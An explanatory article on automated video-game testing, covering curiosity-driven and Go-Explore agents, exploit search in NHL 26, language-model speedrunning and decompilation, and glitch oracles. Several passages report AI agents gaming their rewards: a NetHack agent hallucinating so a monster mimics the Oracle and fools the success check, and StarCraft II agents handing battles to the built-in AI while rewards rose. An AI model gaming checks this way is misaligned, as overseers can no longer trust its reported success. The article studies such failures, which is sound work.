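An agent that seeks a goal mostly tests the parts of a game that lie between it and the goal. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) removed the goal and rewarded agents for visiting places they had rarely visited. Their map was 500 metres long, 500 metres wide and 50 metres high, with lifts, climbable walls and series of jumps.

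The program keeps a list of visited points. When an agent is more than 5 metres from every point on the list, the program adds its position as a new point with a count of 1. Otherwise it adds 1 to the count Nᵢ of the nearest point. The reward is

R = 0.5 × (1 − Nᵢ/500)

A new point therefore earns 0.499, the 250th visit earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing. This is a form of count-based curiosity.

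Each agent played for one minute, then restarted at a point chosen from the list with probability proportional to 1/Nᵢ. In about 24 hours, 320 agents sharing one policy reached about 90 per cent of an estimated 25,000 reachable points. That is 320 days of play if the game ran at normal speed. Agents that pressed buttons at random reached only the easily accessible areas, even with the same restarts.

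The agents found the errors the researchers had planted and several others. In one spot, an agent got stuck between two objects until the physics engine, the part of the game that moves objects and separates overlapping ones, threw it into the sky and out of the map. In another, the slope of two walls at a corner let agents climb onto a platform that players were supposed to reach by lift. A gap between two platforms trapped agents that fell into it.

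Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, achieved similar coverage without any learning. They adapted Go-Explore, a method that saves promising states and explores from them:

1. The agent presses random buttons.
2. Whenever it is more than 1 metre from every recorded position, the program records the new position.
3. After every 128 steps, the program picks a recorded position, returns the agent to it and continues from there.

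In one version, the chance of picking a position s is proportional to 1/n(s), where n(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, much as in EA's restarts. In another, the chance is proportional to 1/d(s), where d(s) is the distance from s to the nearest part of the navigation mesh that no agent has reached.

Sixteen agents running in one copy of the game covered a city map of 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres in 10 hours on a single machine. The program flags any recorded position more than 3 metres from the navigation mesh as unexpected. On the city map, these positions showed where agents could leave the intended area. On another map, agents climbed tall structures and fell off into places where no player should be.

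On the city map, the version based on the navigation mesh covered the whole mesh soonest, but it found far fewer positions in total than the version based on visit counts. This makes sense because the mesh covers the areas where designers expect characters to walk, so a search that aims for it spends less time elsewhere.

Lu and colleagues also tested a learned curiosity reward. One neural network, f, has fixed random weights, and a second, g, learns to predict f's output. The reward for a state s is the prediction error, ‖f(s) − g(s)‖², which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as g trains on them. With the same restarts, agents trained on this reward were ahead of random agents at first but later fell behind. Lu and colleagues suggest that what the agents learned in one part of the map did not carry over to others.

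This seems to contradict EA's result, in which trained agents did much better than random ones. The restarts probably explain much of the difference. EA's agents restarted every 3,000 steps from points 5 metres apart, while the Go-Explore agents restarted every 128 steps from points 1 metre apart. When restart points are close together, random presses only have to move the agent a very short distance before the program saves the progress. The maps also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much learning helps.

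The behaviour that a novelty reward produces depends on what counts as new. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes an agent that was rewarded for new screens in *Pokémon Red*. It stopped in the first town next to animated flowers and water, because the animation kept producing new screens. Its developer fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens before one counted as new.

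Rewards based on position avoid that problem but don't reflect anything else about the game's state. An agent would get no reward for triggering a leftover-state glitch, such as Mario "climbing" a vine that isn't there, if agents had often visited that location.

A related problem is that the same game state can lead to different code running, depending on what the player does next. *CA2* (Chidambaram Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), a study from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, therefore trained an agent to make the game run a chosen function in its code. The agent received a reward of 0 in each step in which that function ran and −1 in every other step. It also received the call stack, a list of the functions the game was running. In two small games, with 94 and 24 target functions, it did better than agents without this list.

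Full game engines run too slowly for the millions of trial steps that reinforcement learning usually needs, especially while a tool is recording every function. Chidambaram Adaikkappan and colleagues instead trained their agent on recordings of people playing, about 100,000 steps for one game and 20,000 for the other. This probably loses some of the benefit of a tester that doesn't know how people usually play, because the agent also learns which actions people don't bother to try.

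*Wuji*, a testing system from 2019, trains a population of agents on both progress and novelty. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), its evaluation included two commercial combat games and uncovered three new bugs that the developers confirmed.

### Rewarding different ways to score

A studio may also want to know every easy way to win. EA's human testers look for such exploits in the ice hockey series *NHL*, where a player who finds a shot that the goalie can't stop will use it over and over. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to look for these exploits in a development version of *NHL 26*. They are weaknesses in the behaviour of the game-controlled goalie, not errors in the physics of the puck or the ice.

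The agent controls one attacker against the goalie. It receives the position, speed and direction of the puck, net and goalie relative to itself, and uses the same controller sticks and most of the same buttons as a human player. It can act only once every five frames, and the program smooths its stick movements, so that people can copy what it finds. It earns a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and taking shots that the game rates as likely to score.

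Fuchs and colleagues first ran ordinary training 20 times from different random starting values, with each run taking 16 to 152 minutes. The agent learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal in 9 runs and a backhand shot from the right in the other 11. If other strategies had a combined chance of 14 per cent per run, 20 runs would produce at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Repeating ordinary training is therefore a slow way to find a third strategy. A studio would have to improve the goalie's defence against the first two before the agent was likely to learn another.

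The iterative method makes this unnecessary by changing the reward instead of the goalie. After each training run, the program lets the agent score 100 goals and records the average position of its shots and the most common type of shot. It then trains a new agent from scratch. If z is the type and position of a shot, the reward for agent i is

rᵢ(z) = 0 if an earlier strategy used the same type of shot within 2 metres of this position

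rᵢ(z) = r(z) otherwise

Here r(z) is the ordinary reward. A backhand counts as new even if it comes from the same spot as an earlier snapshot, and so does a second snapshot from 3 metres away. The program keeps a strategy only if it scores in at least 10 per cent of attempts.

Fuchs and colleagues ran the method twice on a single PC, taking 14 hours for 10 iterations and 48 hours for 30. Each iteration took about an hour and a half, which is within the range of an ordinary run. The method found both ordinary strategies and eight others.

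When the researchers showed the results of their first run to the *NHL* team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. Fuchs and colleagues don't identify the strategies, to avoid helping players cheat. They don't report any exploit that the testers had missed. They also don't say how many exploits the testers knew in total, so the share that the method found is unknown.

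Some of the agent's strategies surprised the researchers. It learned to score without shooting, which exposed a bug in their own program. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so at first it could not exclude these goals from later rewards. The team fixed this by using the puck's last position before any goal scored without a shot.

In the longer run, new strategies became rarer:

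| Iterations | Trained | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11–19 | 9 | 6 |
| 20–30 | 11 | 3 |

The researchers stopped there because finding more strategies in a practical amount of time had become unlikely. The slowdown applies only to strategies that this training method can find and that this rule counts as different. The two runs found mostly the same strategies, but each found at least one that the other missed.

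The 2-metre rule can also fail to exclude an old strategy. One agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. Its average shooting position lay between them, and about a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from that average. The next agent could still earn reward for repeating those shots. If an agent shot equally often from two places more than 4 metres apart, the rule would exclude neither.

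Fuchs and colleagues chose the rule despite this weakness because a tester with no training in RL can understand and change it, for example to 4 metres. Testers can also start with a list of known or intended strategies, so the agents look for others. But a person still has to watch the results, because the method can't distinguish an exploit from a clever shot the designers wanted to allow.

### Errors that nobody was looking for

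Agents had found errors in games before anyone trained them as testers. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested how well an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s and an alternative to standard RL, could play old Atari games. In each round, the method made 798 copies of a neural network with small random changes, let each play the game, and combined the changes from the 50 with the highest scores.

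In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and changes their colours to finish a level. One agent learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of similar anecdotes, says that people already knew about this trick.

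The other find was a new bug. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped around in a way that seemed random. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. The trick was also unreliable. They tested the trained agent in 30 games, each starting with a short random period without input, and it got a low score in 22 of them. Only one of three training runs had an average score high enough to suggest it had found the bug.

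Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar a year later. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), they trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using objects.

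After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but at around 380 million games the seekers began to move boxes to the locked ramps, climb the ramps onto the boxes, and ride the boxes to the shelter.

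This "box surfing" worked because the program let agents push themselves forwards whether or not they were on the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it moved the box as well. Players of *Quake* also gained speed because of what the code let them do in mid-air. The seekers found the trick about 270 million games after the previous new strategy appeared. Training took 34 hours to reach 132 million games, so reaching box surfing at 380 million would take about four days at the same speed. A team that stopped after a day and a half would have seen no sign of it.

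Dharna and colleagues describe two more tricks from the same project. In an early version, the world had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. The hiders then learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine let the ramps through the boundary, out of the seekers' reach.

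Other agents in the collection exploited flaws in code that researchers had added to a game. One task in the dungeon game *NetHack* was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. In a 2024 study, one agent appeared to succeed in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier agents. It stayed on the first level and ate a poisonous mould that makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters randomly change their appearance. The researchers' code checked only whether something that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent, so it recorded a success when a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance. The hallucination worked as the game's designers intended.

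A group of agents being trained to fight in *StarCraft II* learned to leave the area where the researchers' program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and won battles for them. The researchers saw the rewards rise as they had hoped, and discovered the trick only when they watched the agents play.

*AgentGarten* (October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with an agent that had already learned from other data and controlled its character by writing short programs. In a game with one hider and one seeker, the hiders built a shelter by the fourth round and the seekers used a ramp by the tenth. Each round had five games, so this took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million in the original. But the settings were different, and the agent may have already known what ramps are for. Such knowledge helps an agent find the strategies a person would try first,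 but it is less clear whether it helps or hinders with something like box surfing.

### Problems in large studios

EA estimates that testing all 601 features of the shooter *Battlefield V* by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of work for one person. Scripted bots already do much of this testing. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl et al., 2023) describes how EA added reinforcement learning to these bots for *Battlefield 2042* and the 2023 version of *Dead Space*.

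They used it only where scripts had trouble, for flying helicopters in *Battlefield* and for moving without gravity in *Dead Space*. The scripts still chose where to go and passed the agent a list of points to fly through. The reward in each step was

r = a/ℓ + bφ + cδ + eh

Here ℓ is the agent's distance from the straight line between the last point and the next, φ measures how directly the agent faces the next point, δ is how much closer it has come to that point since the last step, and h is 1 when it arrives and 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b, c and e are the weights of the parts. Helicopters also lost reward for flying on their side or upside down.

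Only the third part resembles the reward that led EA's earlier agent through a wall. The first part rewards the agent for staying on the planned line, so this design is better suited to checking that a helicopter can reach every intended place than to finding exploits. Gillberg and colleagues don't report how many errors the agent found.

Gillberg and colleagues' main difficulty was that a game in development keeps changing. The helicopters' controls changed so often, and were at first so hard to use, that even expert players struggled. The researchers call it virtually impossible to train agents on the version that developers are working on. They recommend training on a copy of the most stable version and accepting updates only once training works. The agents then test a slightly outdated game, and the team will almost certainly have to retrain them later.

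Errors in the game can also spoil an agent's training. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) points out that a single-frame fault affects a trained agent only while it lasts, but during training it can damage everything the agent learns afterward. For this reason, agents that seek novelty may fail in the buggy early versions of a game, where a studio most needs testers.

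Agents also gather experience slowly in large games. *Battlefield 2042* is multiplayer, so EA could put 250 agents on five servers. *Dead Space* is for one player, and the team could run only seven agents at once. At the same game speed, seven agents would need about 36 times as long as 250 to collect the same amount of play.

When EA ran a game faster than normal to speed up training, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start because the physics engine could no longer check collisions properly. An agent trained this way could learn to exploit errors that don't occur at the speed people play.

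EA instead reduced the computation needed for training by using a flat level without buildings or other obstacles, then moved the trained agents to the full game. The agents had to be simple enough to run in that game. The game's existing bots take less than 100 microseconds to make a decision, and Gillberg and colleagues treat this as the limit for RL agents too, which rules out large neural networks.

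If an exploit doesn't appear in a new training run after a repair, the repair may have worked, or the agent may just have learned something else. Rerunning the old agent doesn't show which, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make that agent fail even if the exploit still works. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave it to human testers to repeat the exploit by hand.

Some studios are trying models that don't need training for each game. According to PlayGround.ru's *Square Enix доверила искусственному интеллекту тестирование игр*, Square Enix has started using Google's Gemini to automate part of its testing. The tool interprets the screen and operates the controller itself.

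## Language-model agents as speedrunners and code readers

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. An agent built on one can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. EA's reinforcement learning agents started with no information about a game, but a language model has usually been trained on walkthroughs, speedrunning forums and a lot of source code. It can also read a game's code and look for mistakes, which a search program like JaffarPlus can't do.

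### Playing for speed

SpeedrunBench, a speedrunning benchmark that Fujinuma and colleagues released in September 2026, has ten games, and the paper reports results for five. Some famous games have open-source counterparts that probably appear much less in the models' training data, such as *SuperTux* for the Mario games and *Tuxemon* for *Pokémon*.

Agents either play live or edit a list of inputs. When editing, an agent has 200 turns and normally submits one list per turn. Some agents start from an existing run, while others have to write their own.

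| Task | Starting run (frames) | Best result (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Blue*, first badge, live | none | 160,021 |
| *Pokémon Blue*, first badge, editing | 160,021 | about 121,000 |
| *Tuxemon*, first gym, editing | 105,400 | about 99,200 |
| *SuperTux*, first level, editing | 9,498 | 8,412 |
| *SuperTux*, first level, editing | none | 1,844 |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, whole game, editing | 18,834 | 18,831 |

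Only three models earned the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* when playing live. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record, set in a category that forbids glitches, is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes and 14 seconds, which is about four times as fast as Claude's run. Claude lost much of its time to two defeats, and the largest improvement in the editing test came from avoiding one of them.

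The stronger agents did worse when they started from an existing run. In *SuperTux*, all eleven agents received the same slow run of 9,498 frames, and none got below 8,412. Eight of them could also finish the level without a starting run, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fastest of these, only reached 9,428 when it started from the slow run. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that an agent with a working run makes small changes to it and keeps its route. The people who made the 2012 *Super Mario 64* run had a similar blind spot when they estimated how much more time could be saved.

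The number of trials also made a large difference. In another test, which allowed up to 200 lists to be replayed per turn instead of one, GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds (about 2,250 frames) in the first level of *Super Mario Land*. An agent with one trial per turn had stopped improving at 3,599 frames.

According to Fujinuma and colleagues, the number of trials mattered more than the choice of model. The evidence for this is thin, because the agents also had different starting points. GLM 5.2 started from a human player's run, and the slower agent started from nothing. But 200 trials is very few by the standards of tool-assisted speedruns (TASes). In February 2026, HappyLee submitted a run of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* to TASVideos that beat its predecessor by 9 frames, and its file lists 70,432 re-records. A re-record usually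 retries a single moment, though, while each of the agent's trials replays the whole run.

### Three frames from an old run

Fujinuma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol an already good run, a 2003 TAS of *Super Mario Bros.* that lasts 18,834 frames, or about 5 minutes and 13 seconds. After 200 turns, the agent had saved three frames. In a separate test, merging two near-optimal runs saved 26 frames over the faster one.

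Three frames is a small part of the time that could have been saved. Niftski's live record of October 2026 is about 19 seconds faster than the 2003 run. A TAS is timed from the moment the console starts, which explains a few seconds of the difference, but more than ten seconds, or over 600 frames, remain. Tricks that nobody knew in 2003 probably account for part of this. The model had very likely read about some of them, but a description of a trick doesn't supply the exact inputs.

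The three frames probably came from the last level, because most other levels can end only at 21-frame intervals. The 26 frames could be one 21-frame interval plus five frames from the last level.

Neither test produced a new kind of glitch, and the editing setting is poorly suited to finding one. Glitch hunters often notice something odd and investigate it long before they have a use for it. In SpeedrunBench, the agent's only feedback is the time at which the run reached the goal, so it can't tell if its inputs briefly put Mario inside a wall without changing that time. It would also get no credit for finding one of the six flaws behind the Moat Door Skip, because they save time only when combined. Fujinuma and colleagues cite the 2026 code-execution glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* as an example of the discoveries speedrunning demands, but they don't report any glitch that an agent discovered.

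They did try to find out how much the agents benefit from having read about a game. The best agent in *Pokémon Blue* shortened its starting run by 24.4 per cent. The best in *Tuxemon* managed only 5.9 per cent, and four of the eleven agents never reached the gym. Kimi K3 was far ahead in *Pokémon* but made no improvement in *Tuxemon*, while Inkling-Small rose from last place to third.

Fujinuma and colleagues infer that the models know *Pokémon* from their training text. This is likely, but the starting runs may also explain part of the gap between the two games. The *Pokémon* run was Claude's live attempt and included two defeats that an agent could remove. The *Tuxemon* run followed a scripted route.

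### Newer models

The strongest models tested in SpeedrunBench date from summer 2026, and better ones appeared within weeks. There seem to be no published SpeedrunBench results for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, but both have since done well in long games.

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won the dungeon game on 21 September, after 37,140 game turns. In January, Kenny had believed that a model could win only with a carefully handmade interface to the game, but GPT-6 Astra wrote its own interface and won on its third attempt. Kenny also let it consult the game's source code.

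Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reports that four Gemini 4 agents finished *Minecraft* in October by killing the Ender Dragon. They took just over a day of play, used about $520 of computing, and wrote 2,783 short programs. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the starting area for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. It played by reading the game's data files and the messages that the server sends to the player's computer, without ever seeing the screen.

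These results show that agents can now play for a long time without getting stuck, which many could not do in SpeedrunBench. They don't show how close the agents could get to a speedrunning record, because the goal each time was only to finish. There seems to be no documented case of a language-model agent finding a speedrunning glitch first, although someone could easily have posted one on a forum without attracting attention.

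### Rebuilding the source code

Decompiling a game means reconstructing source code from the machine code that players receive. In a matching decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game when using the same compiler and settings.

A copy whose bytes are identical to the original program's is ideal for glitch hunters because it has all of the original's errors. Astbury (2026), in *From 8086 to AI*, made a looser copy of the DOS shooter *Xenon 2*, using an AI coding tool to recreate it in JavaScript from its 123,496-byte program file, and then had AI models play it. Any glitch the models found there might be an error in the new code, and some of the original's glitches might be missing.

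Matching also suits AI agents. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that the comparison gives a clear pass or fail, so an agent can work for hours without anyone checking its output. Comparing bytes avoids reward errors like those in the *Arkanoid* and *Tetris* searches, as long as the aim is an exact copy.

Chris Lewis, in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, explains how this works for *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999:

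1. A script estimates how hard each remaining function will be from features such as its number of instructions, branches and jumps.
2. It gives the easiest function to Claude, which writes C code, compiles it and compares the result with the original.
3. If the bytes match, Claude adds the function to the project, checks that the whole game still builds correctly, and saves the work.
4. If Claude makes no progress after more than ten attempts, it is supposed to add the function to a list of difficult ones and stop. The script then moves on to the next.

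Lewis first guessed the weights in the difficulty score. After a few hundred successes and failures, he fitted them to the results and found that his guesses had been far off. He has left the system running unattended for more than eight hours at a time.

*Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes Lewis's earlier method, in which he worked on each function himself and brought in an agent only when he got stuck. According to a chart that Willison (2025) describes, the matched share of the game rose from 20 to 25 per cent in the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November 2025. It then rose to 45 per cent in the 15 days to 2 December, a rate 20 times as high. Some of the increase came from doing the easiest functions first. Lewis estimated that the model he used, Claude Opus 4.5, could match about 79 per cent of the functions.

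By October 2026, agents were working on much larger games. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that one developer rebuilt *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009), with 83 per cent of its functions matching byte for byte. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. TechSpot notes that, for other games, AI has mostly finished work that volunteers had been doing for five or six years.

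In the same month, the site decomp.dev, where volunteers shared tools and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). People with an AI subscription were taking over unfinished projects and racing to release their own versions. This could hurt glitch hunting, because the volunteers who are leaving may include some of the people who know these games' code best.

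### From code to a glitch

Koebler lists searching for glitches as one reason people decompile games. *Super Mario 64* is an example of what someone can find by reading a game's code without playing it. On the TASVideos forum, Personman quotes someone who had found a security hole in another Nintendo 64 game and then took a quick look at the reconstructed code of *Super Mario 64*.

The game stores its sound setting in one byte. If that byte holds too large a number and the player presses the sound button on the file selection screen, the game writes to the wrong part of memory. This can disable some of the code that draws the title screen. The person who found the error gave up trying to turn it into an exploit and left it as a challenge for others. The setting presumably never gets that large in ordinary play, so a player would also need a way to change it.

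A careful reader of the code could spot many of the errors that speedrunners use, such as the missing cap on backward speed in *Super Mario 64* or the mix-up between wishspd and wishspeed in *Quake*. An agent could search a whole game for such patterns much faster than a person could. It would also have to examine the level data to find local errors like the open chimney in Rainbow Ride.

AI-assisted decompilation doesn't yet seem to have led to a documented glitch. The largest projects are only a few months old, so glitch hunters have had little time to use the results. The code may also be hard to read. Lewis warns that much of the model's code is rough, with awkward temporary variables and jumps from place to place, and is little better than the original machine code for understanding a game. He expects people to spend more of their time cleaning it up.

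An AI agent may not need the cleaned-up version. SRE-Bench tests whether agents can work out what compiled programs do without their source code. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0 per cent of the problems on one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, compared with 55.9 and 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

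An agent that finds a suspicious line by reading the code still has to find inputs that bring the game into the right state to exploit it. threecreepio knew about the faulty search in *Super Mario Bros.* from the start but still needed about nine months to find a combination of enemies that triggered it.

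## How an automated tester recognises an error and how many it misses

A search can reach a faulty state and carry on without recording anything unusual. TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 1)* describes a program that plays a four-level copy of *Super Mario Bros.* written in Python. Like Antithesis's system, it stores lists of inputs, returns to the promising ones and extends them at random. It ranks them by

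score = level × 10⁹ + x × 10³ + (999 − time)

where x is Mario's distance along the level. In the fourth level, Mario touched a firebar, became invisible and passed every remaining obstacle. This may have happened only because the game was running at 300 frames a second instead of 60. The program counted it as a win, because the score doesn't depend on whether Mario obeyed the rules.

A test oracle is the rule or judge that decides whether a behaviour is an error, and the difficulty of finding a good one is called the oracle problem. The simplest oracles need almost no information about the game, but the strongest need information about what its designers wanted.

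### Crashes and broken limits

The simplest oracle reports an error when the game crashes. It would have caught the crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* that led to arbitrary code execution, but it would miss the finished exploit, because the players hold buttons that keep the processor running. Its results also depend on the machine. Emulators did not reproduce the crashes in *Super Mario 64*'s parallel universes, so a tester using one would have missed them. A crash oracle would also miss bunny hopping in *Quake* and the boss skip in *Metal Gear Solid 2*, because neither crashes the game.

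A stronger oracle checks an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state. In *Super Mario 64*, a rule that Mario must stay within 8,192 units of the centre would flag him as soon as he reached a parallel universe. In *Quake*, a rule that a player's speed |v| must not exceed 320 would flag a bunny hopper after one perfect frame, when |v| reaches 321.4. But this rule would also flag any player thrown by an explosion, so the tester would have to add exceptions, which could hide real errors.

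An invariant can also repeat the programmer's mistake. A tester who copied the limit "speed ≤ 48" from *Super Mario 64* would accept a Mario speed of −47,553. The rule |speed| ≤ 48 would flag him on the third backwards long jump, when his speed reaches −50. Neither rule would catch Mario climbing a vine that isn't there or winning a race in zero seconds, because his position and speed can be normal in both cases.

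### Checking the game against a model

A behaviour model is a separate program that describes how the game should behave. According to TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model (Part 2)*, a full model includes a transition relation, R(s, s′), which is true if the game may move from state s to state s′. It joins many smaller rules, for example one for walking and one for jumping:

R(s, s′) = φ₀(s, s′) or φ₁(s, s′) or … or φₙ(s, s′)

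Writing all of these rules would mean writing much of the game again, so TestFlows checks properties instead. A safety property forbids something, such as exceeding a maximum speed. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. A causal property works backwards from an effect. For example, if Mario moved right, either the player was pressing "right" or Mario already had speed in that direction. The tester can check this without predicting how far he should have moved.

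A faulty program can satisfy such properties. TestFlows describes an addition function that returns the larger of its two inputs, so that 3 + 5 gives 5. The result is still at least as large as each input, so a test of that property passes. A backwards long jump would also pass the causal check, because Mario already has speed in the direction he moves. The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* would pass if the model, like the game, counted a brick under Mario's foot as ground.

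TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 2)* reports that when the search ran these checks in every frame, many early alarms came from errors in the model. The engine moves Mario when he collides with a brick or a shell, but the model did not include these collisions as a cause of movement. TestFlows made the engine report these corrections, and the model now skips several movement checks in the frame where one occurs and in the next. This removes false alarms, but wall clips also happen during collision corrections, so the model could miss them.

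Two new properties cover part of the gap. Mario must not overlap a solid object, and he must not move further in one frame than a set maximum. The search then found several real errors, including one in the fourth level that made Mario teleport:

1. Two solid blocks overlapped by a single pixel. When Mario touched them, the horizontal correction moved him out of one but left him inside the other.
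2. The vertical correction treated this as a bump on the head and pushed him down into the floor.
3. In the next frame, the horizontal correction moved him to the far edge of the floor slab.

When the alarm went off, Mario had moved 6 pixels sideways and 40 vertically. Both distances were within the limits, and only the overlap check failed. That check would also catch wall clips in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, but it would raise many false alarms there, because that game normally takes several frames to push Mario out of a wall.

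A model can also describe the order of events. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) built their oracle from a game's rules and a graph of its story. Such an oracle would flag the Moat Door Skip if its graph required Mario to have a key before he entered the castle basement, even if his position and speed were normal. It could catch the *Metal Gear Solid 2* skip in the same way. Their oracle doesn't check for visual glitches.

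### Judging the picture

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can check a game for glitches without access to the code, using what it has learned about how bodies and objects behave. *GlitchBench* (2023), an early test of this ability, used screenshots of glitches that players had often posted because they were funny.

In *VideoGameQA-Bench*, Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on a wider set of tasks. The best scores were 82.8 per cent for deciding whether a screenshot contained a glitch, 78.1 per cent for doing the same with short videos, and 87.8 per cent for deciding whether an object was clipping into a character. The best score was only 36 per cent when a model had to find a glitch in a 50-second video and identify the frame where it began. Models often failed to notice unnatural body positions, shaking objects and missing items,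 such as a gun that should have been in a character's hand.

Most of these models received one frame per second of video. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, an error visible for a single frame has a 1 in 60 chance of being sampled.

*RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 frames from one game, half of which showed a planted glitch, such as a floating character or a missing object. Each model judged every frame alone and then beside a clean frame that people had picked from the same video. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision, the share of flagged frames that contain a glitch.

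| Model | What it received | Faulty frames flagged | Clean frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | One frame | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | The frame and a clean one | 64% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One frame | 61% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The frame and a clean one | 98% | 71% |

In practice, nobody picks out a clean frame in advance, so the program compares each new frame with the last one it judged clean. With this method, GPT-5 flagged 48 per cent of the faulty frames. In a test of the method on 1,000 frames from real gameplay videos, the program flagged 91 per cent of the faulty frames but also 71 per cent of the clean ones. A third of the frames it had judged clean and used for comparison contained a glitch.

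In a single frame, a *Quake* player moving at 640 units a second can look the same as one moving at 320. *TempGlitch* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on glitches visible only as a change from frame to frame. The models did little better than chance, and neither larger models nor more frames per second reliably helped.

Models also mistake odd but intended behaviour for glitches. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models describe the glitches in 5,238 clips from 120 games. In a clip from *Human: Fall Flat*, whose characters are meant to be floppy, one model reported a character's twisted limbs as a glitch and missed a crane that was falling apart. The best unaided model scored 26 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Zheng and colleagues then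 built a system in which the model argues for and against each suspected glitch before deciding. This and other additions raised the average score of six small models from 14 to 36 per cent.

The models in all these tests are older than the agents that finished *NetHack* and *Minecraft* in autumn 2026, and newer models may do much better. A good image model would probably notice Mario climbing empty air or running across the invisible floor of a parallel universe. It would have little chance of detecting the *Metal Gear Solid 2* skip, because the error is a flag in memory and the picture looks normal.

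In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 41 hours of automated test footage from an EA shooter. They selected 19,738 frames, about one every seven and a half seconds, and a small OpenAI model flagged 2,002 of them. On average, half of the flagged frames in a video showed a real bug. In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47 per cent were on-screen error messages, which a simple text reader could find, and only 3.1 per cent concerned physics or collision.

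The study does not report what share of the faulty frames the model missed, but its figures suggest roughly four in five. The model was right on 72 per cent of frames and wrong on about 5,500. About 1,000 of those errors were false alarms, which leaves about 4,500 missed faulty frames, compared with 1,000 correctly detected. This estimate could be quite far off, because it applies per-video averages to all frames together and conflicts with the study's description of faulty frames as rare.

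### Human review

People who know a game can judge whether its designers would have wanted a behaviour, so the *NHL 26* researchers left the final decision on each exploit to human testers. Such people can also recognise an error that nobody wrote a rule for, like the non-existent room on Antithesis's map of *Metroid*.

Reviewers' time is the main limit. According to Lu and colleagues, nobody watches most automated test footage from start to finish unless they suspect a critical error. People also explain away what they see, as Macil did as a child after bumping into the invisible walls of *Super Mario 64*. And they miss effects that are barely visible on screen, such as the small loss of speed that players of *Trip World* found by watching the game's memory.

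### Planting bugs to count the misses

Testers can't work out what share of errors they miss unless they know the total. One solution is to plant errors and count how many a tester finds.

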